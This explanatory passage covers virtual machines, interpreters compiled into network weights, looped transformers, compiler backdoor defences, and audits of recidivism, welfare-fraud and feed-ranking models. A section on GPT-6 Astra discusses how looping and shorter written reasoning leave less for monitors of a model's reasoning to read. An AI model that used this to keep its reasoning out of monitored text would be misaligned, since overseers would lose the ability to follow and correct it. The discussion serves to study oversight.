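Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, argued in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002) that virtual machines have real causes and effects and are not just a convenient way of describing the chip, even though the chip does all the physical work. He compared them with poverty, which is not a physical thing but can still cause theft. When a chess program detects that a move gives checkmate, that event makes a piece move on the screen. Nobody can define checkmate in terms of voltages, and people could change the rules of chess without changing the laws of physics.

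Critics object that the physical events in the chip are enough to produce the result, leaving no causal role for the checkmate. Sloman replies that they treat causation as a kind of fluid in fixed supply. If a cause is something that makes a difference to what happens, the physical events and the checkmate can both be causes. The piece would have stayed where it was if the voltages had been different, or if the program had found no checkmate. Nanda and colleagues relied on a similar idea of cause when they removed frequencies from their addition network.

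Sloman also denies that the parts of a virtual machine must match the parts of a chip in any simple way. The same virtual machine can run on very different hardware. Even on a single computer, the software that manages memory may keep moving data, so the location of a chess position can change from moment to moment. The same sequence of operations in the processor can belong to quite different processes, depending on the context. Virtual parts can also fit together in ways that physical parts can't. For example, two lists in a program can each contain the other.

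If this is right, an engineer who recorded every voltage in a computer, but knew nothing else about it, would find it very hard, though not necessarily impossible, to discover that it was playing chess. Kell's proposal would let a debugger find a virtual machine's functions in memory, but it relies on someone who already knows how the virtual machine uses that memory. Sloman's argument is a reason to expect that working this out from the physical record alone will be hard, and that describing each physical part separately may miss what the system is doing.

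Some defenders of the old theory that people think in something like a computer language also appeal to virtual machines. They hold that brain cells, however messy, could together run a virtual machine that handles the language's symbols. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, objects that this assumes what they need to prove. In computing, a virtual machine consists of data and instructions in digital memory, together with a processor that finds them by their addresses and carries out the instructions. A brain could run one only if it already had such a memory and processor, which is the point in dispute. Piccinini argues that brains do not have them.

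The objection succeeds against anyone who uses "virtual machine" in that strict sense. Piccinini was replying to two anonymous readers and to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Sloman seems to use the term more broadly, for any organised system that processes information and runs on a physical one. The broader meaning avoids the objection but gives researchers much less idea of what to look for in a brain. Piccinini also points out that many different internal designs can produce the same behaviour, so people have to examine a system to find out which design it has. People have to examine trained networks for the same reason.

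### Programs that run inside a network

A neural network normally runs as a program on a digital computer, but its weights could in principle implement another computer that runs its own programs. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* explains how to choose a transformer's weights so that it works as a simple computer when run in a loop. The input holds both the instructions and the memory. A fixed number of layers is enough for basic operations such as calling a function or choosing between two instructions.

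*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) presents a more practical version from the company Percepta. The network's weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a set of instructions that web browsers can run. According to a daily.dev summary, the network can run C programs for millions of steps without any outside tool and has solved an extremely hard Sudoku.

To run a program, the network has to fetch values from memory. It does this with attention, the part of a transformer that compares a query with a list of keys and uses the best match. According to austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, which checks Percepta's claims, the keys are points on a parabola. One way to arrange this is to give address i the key (2i, −i²) and to look up address j with the query (j, 1). The match between them is

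2ij − i² = j² − (i − j)²

which is largest when i equals j. A search for address 3, for example, gives scores of 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 at addresses 1 to 5. Because the scores rise to a single peak, the computer does not need to check every address. It can compare two neighbouring scores in the middle, discard the half that slopes away from the peak, and repeat. With a million addresses, this takes about 20 comparisons.

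People put the interpreter in Percepta's network. The post on austegard.com describes it as compiled directly into the weights, much as an ordinary compiler turns a program into instructions for a chip. The networks that GPT-6 Astra writes as lists of weights are also designed. These networks show what weights can contain, but they are weak evidence about what training produces. Researchers have found learned procedures in trained networks, such as addition on a circle, but a procedure for one task is far more limited than an interpreter, which can carry out any procedure it finds in its input.

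If training produced a general interpreter, reading the weights would be less useful, because the weights would hold the interpreter and the input would hold the program. Even a complete account of the weights would not show what the model was going to do. Similarly, someone can know everything about the Java virtual machine without knowing what a particular Java program does. Language models already follow instructions in their prompts, so auditors face a milder version of this problem today.

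### Looped models and GPT-6 Astra

Companies have begun to train looped transformers, though for a different purpose, which is to get more computation without adding weights. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes an open model called Nanbeige4.2-3B that runs each token through its 22 blocks twice. Each token therefore gets 44 steps of processing from 22 sets of weights. Another open model, Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 steps.

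Looping makes the weights harder to explain. A block receives different activations on each pass, so it may perform a different function each time, and researchers cannot tell which from the weights alone. But researchers with access to the model can record its activations on every pass, as they can in an ordinary network.

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news outlet The Information reported that the model uses looping, and suggested that this makes its reasoning harder to read. OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra loops, but Raschka thinks it highly likely, based on the report and good published results with looping.

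OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit a looped model or, equally, one with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

Depth matters because models like Astra do part of their reasoning in text, writing out intermediate steps. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. In an ordinary transformer, a chain of steps that avoids the written text can be no longer than the number of layers, counting a repeated layer each time it runs. A longer chain has to pass through written tokens, where a person or a monitoring program has some chance of following it. If Pachocki's figure covers all the computation between tokens, Astra's longest unwritten chain is at most twice as long as GPT-4's, although Astra may achieve more with each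 step.

A different kind of loop would remove that limit. Raschka describes a design from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, in which the final activations for one token feed directly into the computation of the next. A chain of reasoning could then continue for as long as the model writes, without appearing in the text. The reports about Astra concern repeated layers, which would not have this effect.

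According to Raschka, OpenAI's system card for Astra, a document about the model's abilities and risks, links the decline in monitoring since GPT-5.6 Sol mostly to shorter and less informative written reasoning. He suspects that better models make fewer mistakes and so need fewer words. He notes that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to do equally well, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

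His explanation is plausible, but a monitor has less to read whatever the cause. Pachocki himself calls monitoring written reasoning fragile and thinks it is getting worse for reasons that do not depend on architectural changes. If he is right, people who worry about Astra's reasoning should not focus too much on whether it loops.

### Layers that people can verify

People wrote the compilers and virtual machines beneath a model, so they can often check them far more thoroughly than they can check the model. There is now a good test for Thompson's trick, for example. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a doctoral dissertation from 2009, sets it out. For a compiler that normally compiles itself, it goes like this:

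1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 will usually look different from the suspect compiler, because the unrelated compiler translates code differently. But it should behave as the source code specifies, so in step 2 it should produce exactly the file that an untampered copy of the suspect compiler would produce. If the suspect compiler contains a hidden addition, the files in step 3 will differ, unless the unrelated compiler inserts the same addition. The person running the test can choose the unrelated compiler after any attack, or write a new one for the test, which makes it very hard for an attacker to corrupt both.

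Wheeler proved formally that the method works if its assumptions hold, one of which is that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. He also tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate back door. Cox describes another defence. The developers of the Go language build each version of their compiler with an earlier release, going back to one written in C, so anyone can repeat the whole sequence and check the result.

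These methods establish that a compiled program matches its source, but people still have to read the source. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code to the programs it compiled, and that this code could send out data about the programs' use. Wheeler notes that his test would not typically detect such an addition.

Developers can also prove that a layer does its job. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote CompCert, a C compiler, with a computer-checked proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the original program. The proof covers every valid C program, which testing could never do. But it relies on an accurate description of the chip's instructions, and Wheeler considers chips much harder to check than software. Contracts often prevent a chip's designers and manufacturers from finding out everything that is on it. In 2016,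 researchers demonstrated a processor with sabotage that a single employee at a chip factory could have added.

A proof also needs a precise statement of what the software should do. Anthropic's faulty routine was simple to specify: it should return the tokens with the highest probabilities. But nobody can specify as precisely which tokens should have the highest probabilities. Even if engineers verified every layer beneath Claude, they would prove only that the computer does the arithmetic that the weights specify.

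## Does predicting people's behaviour need a model that nobody can read?

Companies and governments use a lot of computation to predict things like whether people will repay a loan, watch a film or commit another crime. Rudin claims that readable models do as well as complex ones on noisy problems, and people's lives are very noisy. Researchers have tested this claim on several kinds of prediction, and whether it holds depends largely on what they try to predict.

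### From a log to a score

Suppose a video service wants to know which subscribers will cancel within a month, so that it can offer them a discount. It logs what each subscriber does, including every visit, film and payment. An analyst condenses each log into a few features, which are the facts the formula will use, and training on past subscribers gives each feature a weight. With four features, the score for one subscriber might look like this:

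| Feature | Weight | This subscriber | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days since last visit | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Failed payments this year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours watched last month | −0.05 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Joined on a free trial (1 for yes, 0 for no) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions and a constant of −2 add up to z = 0. A standard formula turns this total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

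so the predicted chance that this subscriber cancels is 50%.

The service still has to decide who gets the discount. It could send it to everyone who scores above 40%, or to the 10,000 subscribers with the highest scores, in which case one person's offer depends on everyone else's scores. Under the 40% threshold, this subscriber gets the discount only because of the failed payment, since without it z would be −1 and the probability about 27%. An employee who knows that the bank card had simply expired can see that the score is misleading.

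The discount then changes the log. Suppose 50 of the 100 subscribers with this profile would leave without a discount, and the discount persuades 30 of those 50 to stay. The next log shows only 20 cancellations, so a model retrained on it puts the risk at 20%. The service stops the discounts, and cancellations go back up to 50. To avoid this, the service has to account for who received the discount, or withhold it from a few people at random. Recommendation systems have a similar problem, because people can't click on films the service never shows them.

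Many services now feed the whole log to a network instead of choosing features by hand. The network condenses the log into a vector, a list of numbers shaped by training. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes a model, life2vec, that does this with Danish government records. Each life is represented as a series of short artificial sentences about jobs, income, addresses and diagnoses, which the model condenses into a single vector called a person-summary. Training the model to predict death produces a different summary from training it to predict personality.

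The last step can be the same as before, with a weight for each number and a constant, but the numbers no longer have names. The employee at the video service could not tell whether the failed payment had counted, or had counted only because it followed a long absence. Nobody would notice if the network had picked up signs in a subscriber's viewing habits that she had lost her job.

The network's vocabulary is easier to study than its predictions about individuals. Savcisens and colleagues gave life2vec 100 arbitrary symbols for levels of income, and training arranged them in perfect order from lowest to highest. This shows that the model learned how the income levels relate to each other, but it doesn't show how income affected any one person's score.

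### Two facts about a defendant

The best-known comparison between a commercial profile and a simple formula is Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), which tested COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, on defendants from Broward County, Florida. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, COMPAS correctly predicted whether 65.4% of them would reoffend within two years. A formula with seven inputs was correct for 66.6%, and one that used only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS. Online volunteers who read short descriptions of the defendants had a median accuracy of 62.8%.

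None of these figures is impressive. Police rearrested about 48% of the defendants, so anyone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time.

The company behind COMPAS, equivant, disputed the comparison. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* said that the risk score has six inputs, and that most of the 137 items Dressel and Farid mentioned assess defendants' needs instead. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who had no ties to the company, also wrote in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that few of the changeable factors COMPAS records contribute to the overall risk score. If the score does have six inputs, then two inputs did as well as six, which is less surprising than two doing as well as 137. Rudin's worry about clerks mistyping one of 130 entries would also apply much less to the risk score. Outsiders can't check this in the formula, because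 it is secret. COMPAS may be quite simple, so its failure to predict better than two inputs is weak evidence about complex models.

The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their two-input formula on the data they used to build it, which would make the formula look more accurate than it was. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) trained such a formula on 6,214 of the defendants and tested it on 1,000 others. The formula gave a random reoffender a higher score than a random non-reoffender about 72% of the time. In its response, the company described 70% on this measure as the increasingly accepted standard for a good tool. But all these defendants came from the same county, so the test doesn't show that the formula would work elsewhere.

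*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020), which Rudin co-wrote, is a better test of whether complexity improves prediction. It compared readable and black-box models on records from Florida and Kentucky, for six types of crime and two time periods. Several readable models, some of which fit in a simple table, predicted as well as the black boxes and better than COMPAS.

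The volunteers' success may not show that courts can do without a formula. Holsinger and colleagues objected that the volunteers had an unfair advantage, because they saw only facts relevant to reoffending and learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got similar results, with volunteers right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a simple statistical formula 68%. They then made the task more like a judge's work. For one set of records, in which 9% of people had returned to prison, volunteers saw 15 facts about each person and got no feedback. The half they rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with about 50% expected in a half chosen at random. The figure was 74% for the half rated riskiest by an existing checklist and 80% for the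 half rated riskiest by a statistical formula.

This is a good argument for using a formula, but not for using an opaque one, because the formula that performed best was a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the four-row table for the video service.

### Predicting how a life will go

Complex models might do better with more information. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, from a study that had followed their children from birth to age nine. The teams also saw how half the families were doing when the children were 15, and had to predict six outcomes for the others, including school grades, eviction and whether a carer lost a job. The score was

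R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone. A benchmark model used four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than even the best predictions were to the actual outcomes.

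*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* cautions that these scores are hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes, because only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 23% had a carer in job training. A model with a low R² can also be useful. Suppose a model picks out a tenth of families, 22% of whom will face eviction, compared with 4% of the rest. Its R² is only about 0.05, but a charity could use the list to decide which families to offer rent advice. A landlord who used the same list to turn families away would be wrong about 78% of them.

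Two thousand training families are also very few for a large network. Savcisens and colleagues had records on about six million Danes, and they argued that such detailed data make accurate predictions about individuals possible. They used life2vec to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11% better than the other methods, which included life tables, logistic regression and older kinds of network. That is a real improvement, but it is still far from reliably predicting an individual's death.

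A larger contest in the Netherlands found no such advantage. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, describe how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The contest used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted parents who did have a child, and recall is the share of actual parents whom the model identified.

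| Data used for training | Simple comparison | Best model | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government registers, about 4 million people | 0.19, from basic demographic facts | 0.59 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
| Survey answers, 987 people with known outcomes | 0.64, from stated plans to have children | 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

On the register data, a transformer based on life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57, slightly below the winner. But the winners on both kinds of data were ensembles that add up the outputs of many decision trees, and people can't readily follow those either. So the contest is stronger evidence against elaborate sequence models than against opaque models in general.

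The simple formula used as a comparison for the registers also looks worse than it should, because it predicted a child only for people whose probability of having one exceeded 50%. Only 15% of people in the registers had a child, so a formula based on a few basic facts would rarely give anyone a probability that high. The contestants could choose their own thresholds, and several tuned them to raise their scores.

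In the survey, a single variable recording whether and when people intended to have children scored 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models did better. When Sivak and colleagues removed the intention questions from two strong models, performance dropped substantially. The registers covered decades of jobs, incomes, addresses and family ties for the whole population, but not what people were planning. The survey's lead over the registers was partly due to births being more common in its sample, and adjusting for this lowered the survey's score to 0.63. Even so, survey answers from fewer than a thousand people were about as useful as register data on four million.

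### The next choice and the next click

Opaque models do much better when the task is to continue a sequence. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, took a language model with 24 billion weights and trained it further on about 65,000 Germans' life histories, written out as text. They cut each history off at a random point and had the model predict the next event and the person's age when it happened.

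| Model | Right event | Right event and age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Tree ensemble (XGBoost) | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |

The lead is small when only the event is scored and very large when age is scored too. Some of these events follow a timetable, as when military service ends after a set period, so the model was partly learning how institutions work. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) also found that such written histories help predict who will move house, beyond what fixed demographic facts can.

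Opaque models have a clearer advantage in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. When tested on people whose data was not used in training, Centaur predicted choices better than psychologists' own models in nearly every experiment. Those models are mostly short formulas, each designed for a particular kind of task.

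In one of the experiments, the two-step task, a player picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to a particular second choice, after which the player may win a reward. Some players repeat whatever was rewarded last time, while others work out which first option usually leads where. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives Centaur's average error on this task as 0.51. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability Centaur gave to the choice a person made, so the typical probability was e^(−0.51), or about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Centaur also reproduced the mix of strategies among human players. The critics point out that it has no explicit mechanism for the planning that some of those players do.

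*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further, calling Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even if the data didn't come from people. This is a serious problem for anyone who offers Centaur as a theory of the mind, but not for a company that only wants to predict what customers will choose.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a readable model. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a short formula predicted badly, then revised the formula to account for them. The new formula predicted about as well as Centaur in the experiment they chose. Without the opaque model, they would not have known which of the formula's errors were worth trying to fix. This is encouraging for Rudin's side, although it was one experiment with simple choices.

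Recommendation systems are the largest commercial use of such predictions. Older ones relied on features that engineers designed. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai and colleagues at Meta (2024) trained a network on the raw sequence of a user's actions to predict the next ones, much as a language model predicts words. A version with 1.5 trillion weights improved the company's measures by 12.4% in live tests. In *OneRec*, Deng and colleagues (2025) reported that a similar system raised watch time on the Chinese video app Kuaishou by 1.6%.

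In both cases the system that the new one replaced was also a large learned one, so these figures don't show how far a readable model would fall behind. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Dacrema and colleagues (2019) could reproduce only 7 of 18 published neural recommenders, and simple methods often beat 6 of those 7. But academic datasets are tiny compared with the logs of a large app, which may make thousands of predictions about each user, learn within seconds whether each was right, and choose among millions of videos. A short formula seems unlikely to predict as well with that much data, and a table with a row for every video would not be readable anyway.

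### Futures that are not in the data

Courts and welfare agencies usually want to predict a single event years ahead, and complex models have improved accuracy least for this kind of prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, argues that the difficulty often lies in what is being predicted rather than in the model. It objects to using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding how to treat that person based on the prediction. One of its seven objections is that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. For example, a carer may lose her job because of a car crash the year after researchers interview her, and no model could predict that crash from the interview. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed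 40 families at length to find out why such predictions fail, and concluded that the causes may apply broadly.

Another of their objections would apply even if the predictions were good. Predicting what will happen is different from predicting what an action will change. The video service's subscribers who are most likely to cancel may include many whom no discount would keep, while a subscriber with a 30% risk of cancelling might stay for a small discount.

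Defenders of prediction can reply that failure with one dataset does not establish a limit on how well behaviour can be predicted. For the Dutch contest, Sivak and colleagues estimated how much error chance alone would cause. They simulated a population in which a model had everyone's age, partnership and plans, and only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure were random. The best possible score in that simulation was well above what any contestant achieved, so some of the error must have another source. It might come from missing information, such as health and genetic records, which the contestants did not have. It might also come from chance in jobs and relationships, which the simulation left out. Nobody knows how much comes from each.

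More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since the best register model improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents.

Defenders also reply that a court has to decide somehow, and that a weak formula may still be better than a judge's hunch. Lin and colleagues' results support this, though their volunteers were not judges. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants no predictions at all. But if much of the outcome cannot be predicted by any model, the court loses little accuracy by insisting on a formula it can read.

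### Whether people use what they can read

Being able to read a model may not help people make better decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The models gave the same predictions, but some used two facts about an apartment and others used eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its inputs and prediction.

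People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, such as its prediction for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

Different circumstances may explain why this result seems to conflict with the story of the asthma rule, which doctors caught because they could read it. Those doctors were experts examining a model before anyone used it, with time to argue about each rule, while the participants were members of the public working through one apartment after another. A readable model may mostly help the people who check it in advance, and do much less for a clerk with a queue of cases.

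*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, the person and the system together did better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision. Where people were already better than the system, adding it tended to help, probably because they could tell when to ignore it. Explanations from the system made no clear difference. The experiments covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, so a good explanation may still help in a particular job. A hospital or court should test that before relying on it.

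*The hybrid confirmation tree* describes an arrangement that doesn't need explanations. A person and a program judge each case separately, and a second person decides whenever they disagree. When Lin and colleagues tested predictions of rearrest without giving people feedback, a formula was right 68% of the time and people were right 62% of the time. At those rates, the arrangement would be right about 70% of the time if everyone's mistakes were independent. In practice they would not be, because the people and the formula look at the same few facts about a defendant and will often be wrong about the same person.

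## What audits and courts have learned about profiling systems

Researchers who studied COMPAS had to work from its scores, because its formula is secret. Outsiders have had more access to other systems. Rotterdam gave reporters a trained model, Amsterdam ran reporters' tests on its own records, and the social network X published much of its code. Each kind of access let outsiders answer some questions but not others.

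### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a learned model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Officials ranked the recipients by the model's score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Investigators checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home, where they reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

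Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom that worked on the story with the magazine WIRED, describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam handed over a trained model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that the negotiations took almost two years and that the city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. The city sent charts of each variable instead, but it mistakenly included the records themselves, without names or postcodes, in the file behind the charts.

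The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, languages, past relationships and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions and each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. That makes up to 4,500 questions, so the reporters learned most by running the model. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the records, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They also compared the scores of the real men and women, and did the same for the other inputs.

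The two comparisons could give quite different results. Parents were 1.7 times as common among the highest tenth of scores as in the records overall. But when the reporters made everyone a parent of one child, the share above the same cut-off was only 1.09 times what it should have been, so most of the excess came from other facts that tend to go with parenthood. Real women, by contrast, scored only about 0.01 higher than real men on average, but changing only the gender made a difference of almost 0.02, so other differences between men and women had hidden part of the effect.

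Language mattered more. The same people were about 2.2 times as likely to land in the top tenth when the reporters listed their Dutch as poor rather than good. Age mattered most. The model had learned to rate young people as higher risk from records that included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of that size would have had about 880.

The access also revealed that Rotterdam had written a program to test the model for bias, which the city confirmed it had not used. The city's internal evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. If the evaluation means that the model found 50% more cases than random selection would, about 68 of every 100 people it selected had done nothing wrong.

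The city did not release the outcomes of past investigations, so Braun and colleagues could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether women had broken the rules more often or the model was wrong about them more often. Some of their altered records also described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. Rotterdam accepted the general finding of bias. It had already stopped using the model in 2021, so the audit came too late to help the people the model had selected.

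### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid these problems. In 2019 its officials began designing Smart Check, which was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes their precautions. The officials chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model designed to be readable, and gave it 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age. They also consulted data-protection officials, the firm Deloitte and a council that represents benefit recipients, which wanted them to stop.

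The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results, from which four measures of fairness follow:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
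|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to people without Dutch nationality on the first three measures, but unfair to Dutch nationals on the last, because a flag against a Dutch national was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

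To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. On the test data, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

The city then piloted the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications with real problems. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project.

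Chance may explain some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22%. A model that treated both alike would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in seven. The real numbers may give stronger or weaker evidence of bias. Distribution shift is another possible cause, since more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the change in bias.

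Readability did not prevent this kind of failure in Smart Check. Its makers could see how each input affected the score, but they did not foresee what would happen with new applicants. They found out quickly because they had decided in advance what to measure.

The reporters could examine the model directly, but European privacy law prevented the city from sharing the applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the reporters instead wrote tests for officials to run, and the officials sent back totals. This protected applicants, but the reporters had to trust the totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Because the totals covered one characteristic at a time, outsiders could compare women with men, or Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, but could not check how the model treated non-Dutch women. Hans de Zwart, a digital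 rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting one bias could leave bias against such combinations in place.

The project also included a comparison between the model and the Amsterdam caseworkers it would replace, which Rotterdam's audit lacked. The caseworkers were themselves more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city went back to relying on them when it abandoned Smart Check.

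### X's published code

X, formerly Twitter, uses learned models to fill its For You feed. They predict how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. The software combines these predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

The weights in this formula can decide which post comes first. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 5% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying to it. If a like and a reply count equally, A ranks first, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.08. Under weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, so B would rank first, with 0.86 to A's 0.37. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* noted that platforms change such weights frequently and that Twitter had already updated its file once.

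*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2023 release as X had updated it in September 2025, about 615,000 lines of code. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they reached its source or found that something was missing. They found 13 such gaps. The missing parts included the ranking model, the real values of 30 weights (all set to zero in the published code), and the instructions X gives its language model, Grok, for labelling posts as spam or low quality.

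In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies those multipliers, but its ranking model still receives the author's subscriber status. Without access to the model, nobody outside X can tell whether that status raises or lowers a score. The code can also label each post politically, for example as left or right. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But the software can record how many posts with each label a user sees, and they could not establish whether X has turned this on or how it uses the records.

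The release still contained unused parts of the 2023 system, including 36 references to settings that are no longer defined. An auditor who did not check which code could still run could have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

X published a separate, rewritten system in January 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X withheld the weights "for security reasons" and gave no information about the training data. In its notes on a May update, X (2026) wrote that it had removed every hand-engineered feature. A network based on Grok now learns what is relevant from each user's history. The update included a small trained model with two layers, so outsiders could run the procedure, but this model may rank posts quite differently from the one X uses.

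In August 2026 X went further and released the parameters that weigh different signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It also began letting some users see labels that may limit their posts' reach. It still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, to stop people from evading them.

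An outsider can now learn how much X values a predicted reply, but not why the network predicts that a particular user will reply. X has moved much of the ranking from written code into learned weights, so publishing the code reveals less. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. Rotterdam's single model file was more useful than X's 615,000 lines of code for learning how a system treats a certain kind of person.

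Bekavac and Mayer suggest using the points where their research could go no further as a list of what to request. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers ask very large platforms for non-public data on systemic risks, though it does not mention source code.

### The right to reasons in Europe

Most people cannot spend two years negotiating for a model to learn about their own scores. In the European Union, they can instead rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

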